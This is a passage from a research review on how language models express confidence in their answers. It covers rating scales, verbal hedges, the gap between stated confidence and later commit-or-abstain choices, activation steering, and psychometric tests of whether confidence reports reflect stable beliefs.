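A different scale might help if a ceiling is part of the problem. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–20 and 0–100 with shifted ones such as 20–100 and 60–100, on which the lowest number still meant no confidence. Ratings from GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick clustered strongly on round numbers on the 0–100 scale, and coarser and shifted scales changed that pattern.

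Shifted scales can show whether a model is using the scale or repeating a familiar number. A model that is 90% sure should write 90 on the 0–100 scale, 18 on the 0–20 scale and 96 on the 60–100 scale. If it writes 90 on the 60–100 scale as well, its rating converts to 75%, because 90 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 100. An analyst would conclude that the model's confidence had dropped, when it may only have ignored the instruction. On a coarse scale such as 0–5, the model cannot report 90% and has to choose between 80% and 100%.

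In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a set of film review sentences, and that more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They got more detail from the same replies by weighting the digits the model could have written by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "85" a probability of 0.1 for one answer, the average is 94. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 for another answer, the average is 91. The model would most likely write "95" both times, but the averages rank the first answer higher.

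This weighting ranked answers better than the written numbers did, without extra computation. Like P(True), though, it measures the model's output probabilities, not the confidence the model states to the user. The improvement suggests that part of the ceiling comes from reducing a spread of possible numbers to the most likely one.

### How researchers turn hedges into numbers

Comparing "I believe it opened in 1869" with "80%" requires giving the hedge a number, and one way to do that is to ask people. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers at five levels of confidence. They collected five human ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 such sentences, then trained a small language model to predict the ratings.

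The trained model's typical error was about 7 points on sentences outside its training data, compared with about 14 points for GPT-5 when asked directly for a score. (Both figures are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) The small model also costs almost nothing to run.

These errors understate how much people disagree, because Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the intended level of confidence. They calculated this range from the raters who followed the instructions most reliably. If the other raters had been similar, about two thirds of the 50,000 ratings would have fallen within it, but only 12,762 did. Some of the excluded ratings came from careless raters, but others probably reflect real differences in how people read a hedge. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer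 is apple".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by describing each hedged statement with a distribution of readers' probability estimates. Two statements can both average 60%, even though nearly all readers might put the first between 55% and 65% and spread their estimates of the second from 30% to 90%. A single number hides this difference. However, the readers in the paper's catalogue of hedges are language models, so the spread of their estimates may not match the spread among people.

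Another approach is to check a hedge against the model's own behaviour. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives hedges probability ranges based on research into how people interpret them, with "possible" covering 40% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 70% and "very likely" 80% to 90%. It then compares the hedge's value with the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict the statement. If a model says "likely" (about 0.6) and 90% of its other answers don't contradict it, the gap is 0.3 and the reply scores 0.7.

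The overall score is an equally weighted average over ten bands of agreement, from 0–10% to 90–100%. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.15 in the next and so on to 0.95, which averages 0.5. Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 when asked only for short answers, so their hedging was barely better than no hedging. An instruction to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59. Training on the models' own answers, with suitable hedges added to the sentences, raised the scores to 0.71–0.79.

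This method needs no answer key, but "certainly" gets full marks even for a misconception, if the model repeats it in every sample.

### Hedges and percentages in the same model

Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with percentages in larger models, using the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and then with a request for a numerical confidence score. The table gives the AUROC for each form of the question (0.5 is chance). A refusal to answer counts as zero confidence.

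| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

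When the question was asked plainly, the wording of the answers was almost uninformative for half of the models. Instructing the models to hedge made the wording more informative for all of them, though only slightly for GPT-5. Neither hedges nor numbers were better for every model. GPT-5's numbers were informative and its hedges were nearly useless, while Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were very informative and its numbers were no better than chance.

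If hedges and numbers ranked a model's answers in the same order, they would have the same AUROC. In Claude Sonnet 4 the two AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.49, which counts against the idea that only small models depend on the kind of reply. The comparison is imperfect because each prompt produced its own answers and may have led to a different number of refusals. These models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. For now, the best explanation of the conflicting studies is that changing the kind of reply matters more than changing the wording, and that the ceiling makes the correlations look worse. The role of model size is less clear.

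How confidence signals rank can also depend on the kind of question. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open model variants with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by sampling agreement and hedges, and stated numbers were the worst. When they removed the answer options and compared only hedges and token probabilities, hedges had a slightly better ECE (0.49 against 0.54), though both were very poorly calibrated.

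In the multiple-choice test, some models chose one of four options and then reported less than 25% confidence in it. That makes no sense as a probability, since the four chances add up to 100%, so the most likely option must have at least 25%. An answer of "20%" may reflect general doubt rather than an estimate of probability.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A hedge could be useful even if a model doesn't use it the way people do. If a model is right 65% of the time when it writes "fairly certain", a user can learn to read the phrase as 65%, as long as that figure stays the same. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven sets of questions. On one set, for instance, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 of those times, or 64.5%.

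Values for verbal phrases that were fitted on one part of a question set worked fairly well on the rest of it, with an average ECE of 0.08. On other sets, the average was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for stated numbers. This limits the earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that fitted values made GPT-4's phrases well calibrated, since values fitted to science exam questions may be wrong for history questions.

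Some of this is unavoidable, because almost any phrase will go with more right answers on an easy question set than on a hard one. But the order of the phrases should stay the same, with "quite certainly" ranked above "probably" on every set. It mostly didn't. The average rank correlation between question sets was only 0.21, and the highest for any model was 0.37.

Small samples could produce such disorder, since the analysis included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times. If a phrase has a true accuracy of 70%, an estimate from ten uses will typically be off by about 14 points. Liu and colleagues checked this by keeping only phrases with at least 100 uses, and the average correlation was still 0.21. More accurate models had steadier phrases, but seven models provide only weak evidence of a trend.

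Readers' interpretations also differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers at four levels of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, seven to ten native speakers read 80 of these answers and gave a lower and an upper limit for the probability the AI seemed to assign to the answer. The average limits were 39% and 61% in English, 47% and 69% in Italian, and 34% and 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to the weakest hedges, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to the strongest ones.

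The study doesn't show whether the speakers or the sentences caused these differences, because GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges separately in each language. Its "low certainty" Italian may be more confident than its "low certainty" Japanese. Showing bilingual readers both versions would help separate the two causes. Either way, someone who scores an Italian answer with English values will misjudge how certain it sounds to Italians. Even within one language, the average reader's range was 22 to 29 points wide, so a ten-point difference between a hedge and a percentage means very little.

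### Longer explanations sound more certain

How people interpret a hedge also depends on the text around it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In one experiment, every answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". Some answers gave no explanation and had a median length of nine words. Others gave a short explanation of 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115 words.

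People gave much lower ratings to "I am not sure" than to "I am sure", but they also gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone, with moderate statistical evidence for no difference.

Readers' confidence scores can be misleading when comparing short answers with long ones. Suppose a model writes "I think it opened in 1869" as a complete reply and uses the same sentence in the middle of a six-paragraph answer about the Suez Canal. Readers will probably score the long answer as more confident, and an analyst could conclude that the model becomes more confident in long answers, when the length has only affected the readers' judgment. An analyst can avoid this by extracting the sentence about the date and having people, or a model trained on people's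 ratings, score it alone. The score will then miss any doubt expressed elsewhere in the answer, such as "I may have some of these dates wrong".

In the same experiments, the models' ordinary explanations left out information that their probabilities contained. The ratings of people who read those explanations had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities for the same answers. Matching the hedge to the model's probability narrowed this gap.

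### Passing and guessing

A choice to pass needs no interpretation of words, because a model either answers or it doesn't. But a single choice gives little information about the model's confidence. Under the scoring rule used by Ghosh and colleagues, a pass shows at most that the model's confidence in its answer is below two thirds, which could be 60% or 5%.

An analyst can measure confidence more finely by varying the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and passing scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 67% for 2, 80% for 4 and 90% for 9. A model that answers the Suez Canal question when the penalty is 2 but passes when it is 4 is behaving as if its confidence were between 67% and 80%. If its stated confidence is 95%, the two measures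 differ by at least 15 percentage points.

This assumes that the model understands the rule and tries to score well. A model trained to be helpful may answer however large the penalty is, and a cautious one may pass whenever a prompt mentions penalties. Both are easy to detect. A model's choices can't be used to measure its confidence if it never switches from answering to passing as the penalty rises, or if it switches at the same penalty for every question, easy or hard.

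Most users don't mention a penalty, which makes a model's passes and guesses in ordinary use harder to interpret. A model that declined every question would never give a wrong answer, but that wouldn't mean it was good at recognizing what it doesn't know.

A model may guess often because it overestimates its chances of being right, or because it estimates them correctly but treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Stating a penalty for wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model guessed much less often when a wrong answer lost 9 points, and the guesses it gave up would mostly have been wrong, overconfidence would not be the main reason for its guessing.

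## What the stated confidence responds to

Suppose a model answers "1869" with 95% confidence in one question format and 80% in another. If these numbers estimate how likely the date is to be correct, at least one is inaccurate. But if the model is only writing the kind of number that assistants usually write after a date, there is no estimate for the format to distort.

A model's stated confidence could be an estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, which is how Finlay and colleagues interpret confidence stated after an answer. In that case, only things that bear on correctness should affect it. The number could instead express how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This readiness usually rises with estimated correctness, but it also depends on the stakes. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may be ready to mention it to a colleague but not to operate based on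 it. The number could also be a habit of speech learned in training, so that the model gives a high figure after almost any answer.

### A rating and a later choice

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared models' stated confidence with what they did next. The experiment had three steps, each in a separate request:

1. The model answered a question.
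2. It saw the question and its answer again, and chose one of ten labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain", for how likely the answer was to be correct.
3. It saw the question and its answer once more, and chose whether to commit or abstain. If it committed, a (fictitious) user would receive the answer. If it abstained, the user would get "I don't know".

The request for a rating didn't mention the later choice. Kumaran then computed two AUROCs for the ratings. One is the usual AUROC for correctness, and the other measures how well the ratings separate the answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

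gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

If the ratings have an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether the model gives or withholds an answer, and 0.60 for predicting whether the answer is correct, the gap is 0.15. Kumaran argues that the gap should be near zero for a pure estimate of correctness, because such an estimate should predict the model's choice only to the extent that the model withholds answers that are likely to be wrong.

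GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B answered two sets of questions without reasoning first: 2,000 factual questions with four options each, and 500 science and maths questions with up to ten. In a separate request, they rated their answers from 0 to 100. The table covers the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
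|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The labels predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations, and the gap was above 0.05 in seven. The gap for token probability did not reliably exceed zero. The choices were still somewhat related to correctness, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

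The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on the science and maths questions, where more than 98% of its ratings were exactly 100. The labels it chose for the same answers did help predict which ones it would withhold, so an analyst who had asked only for numbers would have wrongly concluded that its stated confidence was uninformative.

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. The gap for labels was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probability is a weaker comparison here because, after reasoning at length, a model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. Labels predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

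These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who found that the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models did not predict when the models would pass. The models in the newer study are much larger, and they judged answers they had already given. Either difference could explain the conflict.

### The threshold objection

A large gap can arise even if the rating is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates 60 answers at 90%, of which 36 are right, and another 40 at 50%, of which 18 are right. It commits to every answer it rated at 90% and withholds the rest. Its ratings predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but they predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57. Applying a threshold to a poor estimate is enough to produce this gap of 0.43.

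Kumaran addresses this objection by fitting a straight line that predicts the rating from the token probability, then subtracting the predicted rating from the actual one. The difference, called the residual, is the part of the rating that token probability doesn't account for. If the line predicts 80% for two answers that the model rated at 95% and 65%, the residuals are +15 and −15 points. Kumaran argues that if the ratings were noisy readings of the evidence for an answer, the residuals would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor the choice.

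The residuals of the labels did predict the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but the median for correctness was 0.49. In several combinations the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so the model was more likely to withhold answers with low residuals even though those answers were right slightly more often. The reverse procedure, which removes the labels' contribution from token probability, left a signal that still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the choice (0.63).

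This is good evidence that the ratings don't contain much information about correctness that token probability misses. But it doesn't fully answer the threshold objection, because the residuals would be unrelated to the choice only if the noise affected the rating alone. A model could use the same faulty estimate for both. For example, it might overestimate the chance that an answer naming a famous person is correct, so it rates such answers highly and commits to them. That error would stay in the residual and predict the choice without predicting correctness, which is the pattern in the data. So something other than evidence of correctness affects both the ratings and the choices, but it could be either a readiness to commit or a bad estimate.

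Changing the stakes could separate these explanations. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers to the factual questions when the third request included a warning to be careful, and 35% when it didn't. But its ratings came from a separate request that never included the warning, so the warning couldn't affect them. An analyst could put a warning about the consequences of errors before the request for a rating. The rating should stay the same if it is an estimate of correctness, and fall if it reflects readiness to commit. The warning would have to mention only the consequences, because the one in the experiment also claimed that some questions had no correct option, which is a reason to lower the estimate itself.

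### Changing the internal state

Correlations can't show that confidence causes a model to withhold an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in March 2026, the same researcher and four colleagues tested for causation by changing a model's internal activity, a method called activation steering. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with abstaining as a fifth option. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity on 25 where the preference was weak. They then added the average difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

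Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. When steered most strongly towards confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and got 53.7% of its answers right. When steered most strongly the other way, it abstained on 66.5% and got 59.2% of its answers right. The additional answers it gave when steered towards confidence were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much less often than the ones it gave when it was most cautious.

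These numbers are less conclusive than they look. The researchers selected the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. Steering along a direction that separates low from high probabilities of abstaining could change the abstention rate without affecting confidence in any other sense. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the effect.

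In the same study, the researchers collected the models' stated confidence before offering them the option to abstain. In all four models they analysed, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for token probability and question difficulty. But it predicted correctness less well than token probability did, and its correlation with token probability was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

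The researchers also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the rule strictly. When its confidence, measured by token probability, was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction told it to answer. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the instruction, and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. The link between a model's confidence and its behaviour therefore also depends on how the instruction is worded.

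In the later study, Kumaran compared Gemma 4's internal state after the answers it had rated highest and lowest in confidence, and derived a steering direction from the comparison. Kumaran removed the part of this direction shared with token probability, then used the rest to steer the model while it decided whether to commit to an answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, but steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld few. This is the best evidence that stated confidence and the later choice have a common cause inside the model.

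A probe that read Gemma 4's state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the model computes its choice from its internal state, while correctness also depends on facts it may not have. The effect of timing is more informative. When the probe read the state at the end of the question, its AUROC for the choice was only 0.68, so most of the signal appears once there is an answer to evaluate.

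### Whose answer the model is rating

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer fixed and changed who appeared to have given it. They had six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rate each of a multiple-choice question's four options twice, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message.

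Models gave higher confidence ratings when the answer appeared to be their own, on average by 18 points for percentages, 27 for labels and 16 for P(True). The difference varied a lot between models; for percentages, it was under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, also gave higher ratings to answers that appeared to be its own, by 11 points for percentages, 22 for labels and 8 for P(True).

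The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore doesn't require the model to have had a reason for giving the answer. It seems to come from where the answer appears in the conversation, and perhaps from the wording of the request, which called it "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. A model could arrive at such totals through reasonable estimates based on a false premise. These models answered 73% of the questions correctly on average, so a model that can't judge an option directly, but accepts that it chose that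 option, has a reason to be 73% confident in it. Over four separate conversations, each with a different option, that adds up to 292%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of confidence stated as a percentage by an average of 0.18. But lowering an overconfident model's ratings will usually reduce ECE, and they don't report whether the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

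### Right, wrong and differently spelled answers

Kim and Kang also had models rate answers they had not written, this time without attributing them to anyone. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 5.6 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They rated the wrong answer higher in 22% of pairs and rated the two equally in 46%. However, the models' own answers to these questions were right only 24% of the time, so in most cases they probably didn't know the correct answer and had little basis for preferring it.

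It is harder to justify confidence that changes with the name used for an answer. The 11-point difference mentioned earlier, between two accepted names for a correct answer, is about twice the difference between right and wrong answers. When Kim and Kang used the first listed alternative name on trivia questions, the correct answer was rated 1.9 points lower than the wrong one. The standard name matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the ratings may partly measure how closely an answer resembles what the model would have written. This would also explain why models rated their own wrong answers 4.4 points higher than other models' wrong answers, and about as high as the correct ones.

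In Kim and Kang's tests, the models' stated confidence depended strongly on whether an answer was plausible and only weakly on which plausible answer it was. When the supplied answer came from a different question, such as a place name where the question asked for a person, average confidence was only 18%. These were mostly easier questions, which probably helped keep confidence low. Kim and Kang also cite a 2026 finding by Seo, Lim and Kim that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer, but the 18% result suggests this can't hold for all answers.

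### Token probability as a yardstick

The residual analysis uses token probability to measure the evidence for an answer. But Kim and Kang's experiment showed that token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In eight of their 20 combinations of model and question set, changing this context clearly reversed whether stated confidence or token probability ranked the answers better. Recalibration does not solve the problem, because in all 20 combinations a correction fitted in one context gave worse Brier scores in the other context than a correction fitted in that second context.

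This is less of a problem for Kumaran's results, most of which come from questions with listed options. When Kim and Kang listed the options, changing the context changed the difference in AUROC between the two signals by only 0.04 on average, and never changed which signal was better. But Kumaran read the non-reasoning models' token probabilities only after prompting them to give an answer option and nothing else, so another prompt might give a different gap.

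### Components behind high ratings

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes it further. The researchers replaced a model's wrong answer with the correct one and measured how much more likely the model was to give a high rating than a low one. They kept the cases in which the correct answer sharply reduced this difference, and traced which components caused the change.

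A few components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect. Keeping fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components preserved over 70% of it, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Damping the ten most important components reduced Qwen's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11. As with changing the attribution, this may only have lowered the ratings. A standard statistical correction of the ratings gave a lower ECE than damping in all four comparisons.

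In Qwen, the effect didn't depend on the replacement being correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer ("politician"), another accepted form of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Over many questions, all four kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high numbers by a similar amount. Their lists of the ten most important components also overlapped by at least seven. These components therefore seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model originally gave, and hardly at all to whether it is right.

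But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they looked at cases where it raised confidence, the top ten components were all different from the first ten. So the model may have other components that make its ratings more sensitive to the truth.

Zhao and colleagues tried three other wordings of the request on Qwen2.5-3B to test whether the components depend on its exact wording. The table gives the average change in the preference for high numbers when they replaced the answer, and how many of the original top ten components stayed in the top ten.

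| Request for confidence | Change in preference | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

Two sets of ten drawn at random from only the model's 36 feed-forward blocks would share about three, so an overlap of six to eight is far above chance. Much the same components seem to produce the rating under all four wordings, but the size of their effect varied threefold with the wording. This test covered one small model, one set of questions and only short requests for a rating, so the components involved in a long answer could be different.

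Zhao and colleagues also identified the components that Qwen uses to retrieve the fact itself. Only three of the top ten were also among the top ten for confidence. This is further evidence that the rating isn't a direct measure of how well the model has retrieved the fact.

### Which account fits best

Habit explains part of the evidence, mainly why ratings are so high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six instruction-trained models with their base versions. The average ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the trained ones in their usual chat format. A likely reason is that the systems used to score replies in training often favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct. The researchers cite earlier work on this bias. But habit alone wouldn't explain why ratings predict which answers a model later withholds, or why implausible answers get low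 ratings.

The idea that stated confidence is an accurate estimate of correctness fits the evidence worst, at least in these models. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, and changed when the same correct answer was given under a different name. The best description is probably that the model evaluates its answer after giving it, and that this evaluation guides both the rating and the decision to stand by the answer. The evaluation depends on how plausible and familiar the answer is and whether it appears to be the model's own, and only loosely on whether it is true. This is closer to readiness to commit to an answer than to a good estimate of correctness, but distinguishing it from a bad estimate would require varying the stakes.

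The decision–truth gap may be smaller in newer models. In a small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for correctness. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the gap could be at most 0.06, less than half the median for labels in Kumaran's non-reasoning models. The figure is imprecise, but it suggests that a rating can be a good estimate of correctness when the model is capable and the questions are easy for it.

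Comparisons between short and long answers need to keep the apparent source of the answer the same. Suppose an analyst copies "1869" from a model's long answer about the Suez Canal, pastes it into a new conversation and asks how likely it is to be correct. The date now appears to come from the user. In GPT-5.2, this change of apparent source alone lowered stated percentages by an average of 11 points, which the analyst could easily mistake for an effect of the long answer.

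## When a confidence report counts as a stable belief

A model's stated confidence can move by ten points or more when the question changes form or when the answer seems to come from someone else. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether such shifting answers express an attitude at all, and the same doubt applies to AI models. Resolving that doubt for a particular model requires a definition of belief that its reports could fail to meet.

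As a working definition, a model's confidence in a claim is a stable belief if it meets four conditions:

- It stays about the same when the form of the question changes.
- It changes when the content changes, for example when the date is 1867 instead of 1869 or when the model receives relevant evidence.
- It fits the model's confidence in related claims, such as the claim that the canal did not open in 1869.
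- It predicts what the model does, such as which date it uses in a calculation or which answers it stands by when a mistake is costly.

A report can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. None of them requires the belief to be true, since a person can firmly but mistakenly believe that the canal opened in 1867.

### Why one condition is not enough

A model that says 95% to everything is perfectly stable across forms, but its ratings ignore the content.

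A program that converted the characters of each answer into a number between 0 and 100 would do better. It would give 1869 the same rating in every form of the question and 1867 a different one, although neither rating would be based on evidence. It would fail on related claims, because its ratings for a claim and its denial would not add up to 100%.

Coherence is harder to achieve by accident, but answers can be coherent without expressing beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a set of answers can obey logic and probability while tracking something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe. A model playing a character from a world where the canal opened in 1889 could give answers that are stable, sensitive to content and coherent. If it used 1869 to work out the canal's age outside the role, that would show it had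 stated the 1889 date without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a test of this kind. After a model makes a false claim, it gets a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether it believes the claim.

A confidence report can predict a model's behaviour without reflecting a stable belief. Suppose a model writes a random number as its confidence and then, in the same conversation, stands by its answer only if the number is above 50. The number predicts the choice perfectly, but only because the model can read what it wrote. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving medical cases to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asking for the probability of a disease and for a diagnosis in separate conversations.

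Their results also show that the models whose probabilities best explained their decisions weren't necessarily the most coherent. They tested coherence by checking whether a model's probability for a patient matched the weighted average of its probabilities for subgroups. For example, if 30% of patients smoke and have a 40% risk, and the rest have a 10% risk, the overall risk should be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. The models' figures were typically much further from the weighted average than a simple statistical model's were. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that earlier models broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people do.

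### Several traits by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether a test measures a trait or just reflects the method of testing. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly (convergent validity). Measurements of different traits should correlate less, even when they share a method (discriminant validity).

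For AI models, the traits could be confidence in a date and the historical importance of the event, and the methods could be percentages and verbal labels. An analyst would collect all four ratings for a few hundred facts. If confidence in percentages correlates at 0.75 with confidence in labels, but only at 0.30 with importance in percentages, the ratings mostly reflect the trait being rated. If those correlations are instead 0.15 and 0.60, the ratings mostly reflect how the model uses a percentage scale. The small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested would fail on convergent validity, since the highest correlation between any two formats was about 0.25.

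*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, compared nine symptoms across five protocols. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. These figures fell to 0.62 and −0.07 after the researchers subtracted each participant's own average, because some of the original correlation came from participants who scored high or low on everything. The same adjustment is worth making when pooling several AI models, because a model that rates everything highly in every format will make the formats seem to agree. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), by contrast, two methods of building psychological profiles barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06 for the same trait.

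Random variation in the ratings can also lower a correlation, and there is a standard correction for this. If ratings from two formats have a correlation of 0.60, and each format's ratings have a correlation of 0.75 between two rounds of the same questions (their reliability), the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.80. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied this correction when comparing models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their behaviour.

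### A shift and a reversal

The following invented ratings show why the average gap between two forms is a poor measure of stability. A model rates its confidence in three correct dates in a terse form and again in a long answer. Each figure is the average of many repetitions. The two cases have the same terse ratings but different long-answer ratings.

| Fact | Terse | Discursive, case A | Discursive, case B |
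|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal opened in 1869 | 95 | 80 | 50 |
| Panama Canal opened in 1914 | 90 | 75 | 85 |
| Corinth Canal opened in 1893 | 60 | 45 | 80 |
| Average | 81.7 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| Correlation with terse ratings | | 1 | −0.5 |

In case A, every discursive rating is 15 points lower than the corresponding terse rating. Adding 15 points reproduces the terse ratings exactly, so the two forms contain the same information.

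In case B, the average gap is only 10 points, but the order of the ratings has changed. The terse ratings differ from their average by +13.3, +8.3 and −21.7, and the discursive ratings differ from theirs by −21.7, +13.3 and +8.3. The products of these pairs add up to about −358. The squared differences add up to about 717 in each form, so the correlation is −358/717 = −0.5. Adding a constant or stretching the scale can't fix this, because a correction would have to turn 50 into 95 and 80 into 60. One could write such a rule for these three facts, but would have no reason to expect it to work for a fourth.

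Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends this comparison to any number of facts and forms. Older test theory treats all measurement error as one lump, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, while generalizability theory divides it by source. For confidence ratings, the division is

rating = overall average + fact + form + fact-by-form + repetition

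The fact effect is how much higher or lower the model rates one fact than others, averaged over forms. The form effect is a shift that applies to every fact. The fact-by-form effect is what remains when a form raises some facts and lowers others, and repetition covers the change from one identical request to the next. Each effect has a variance, which a standard analysis of variance can estimate. With the repetitions averaged out, the two cases divide as follows:

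| Source of variance | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 358 (76%) | 0 |
| Form | 113 (24%) | 0 |
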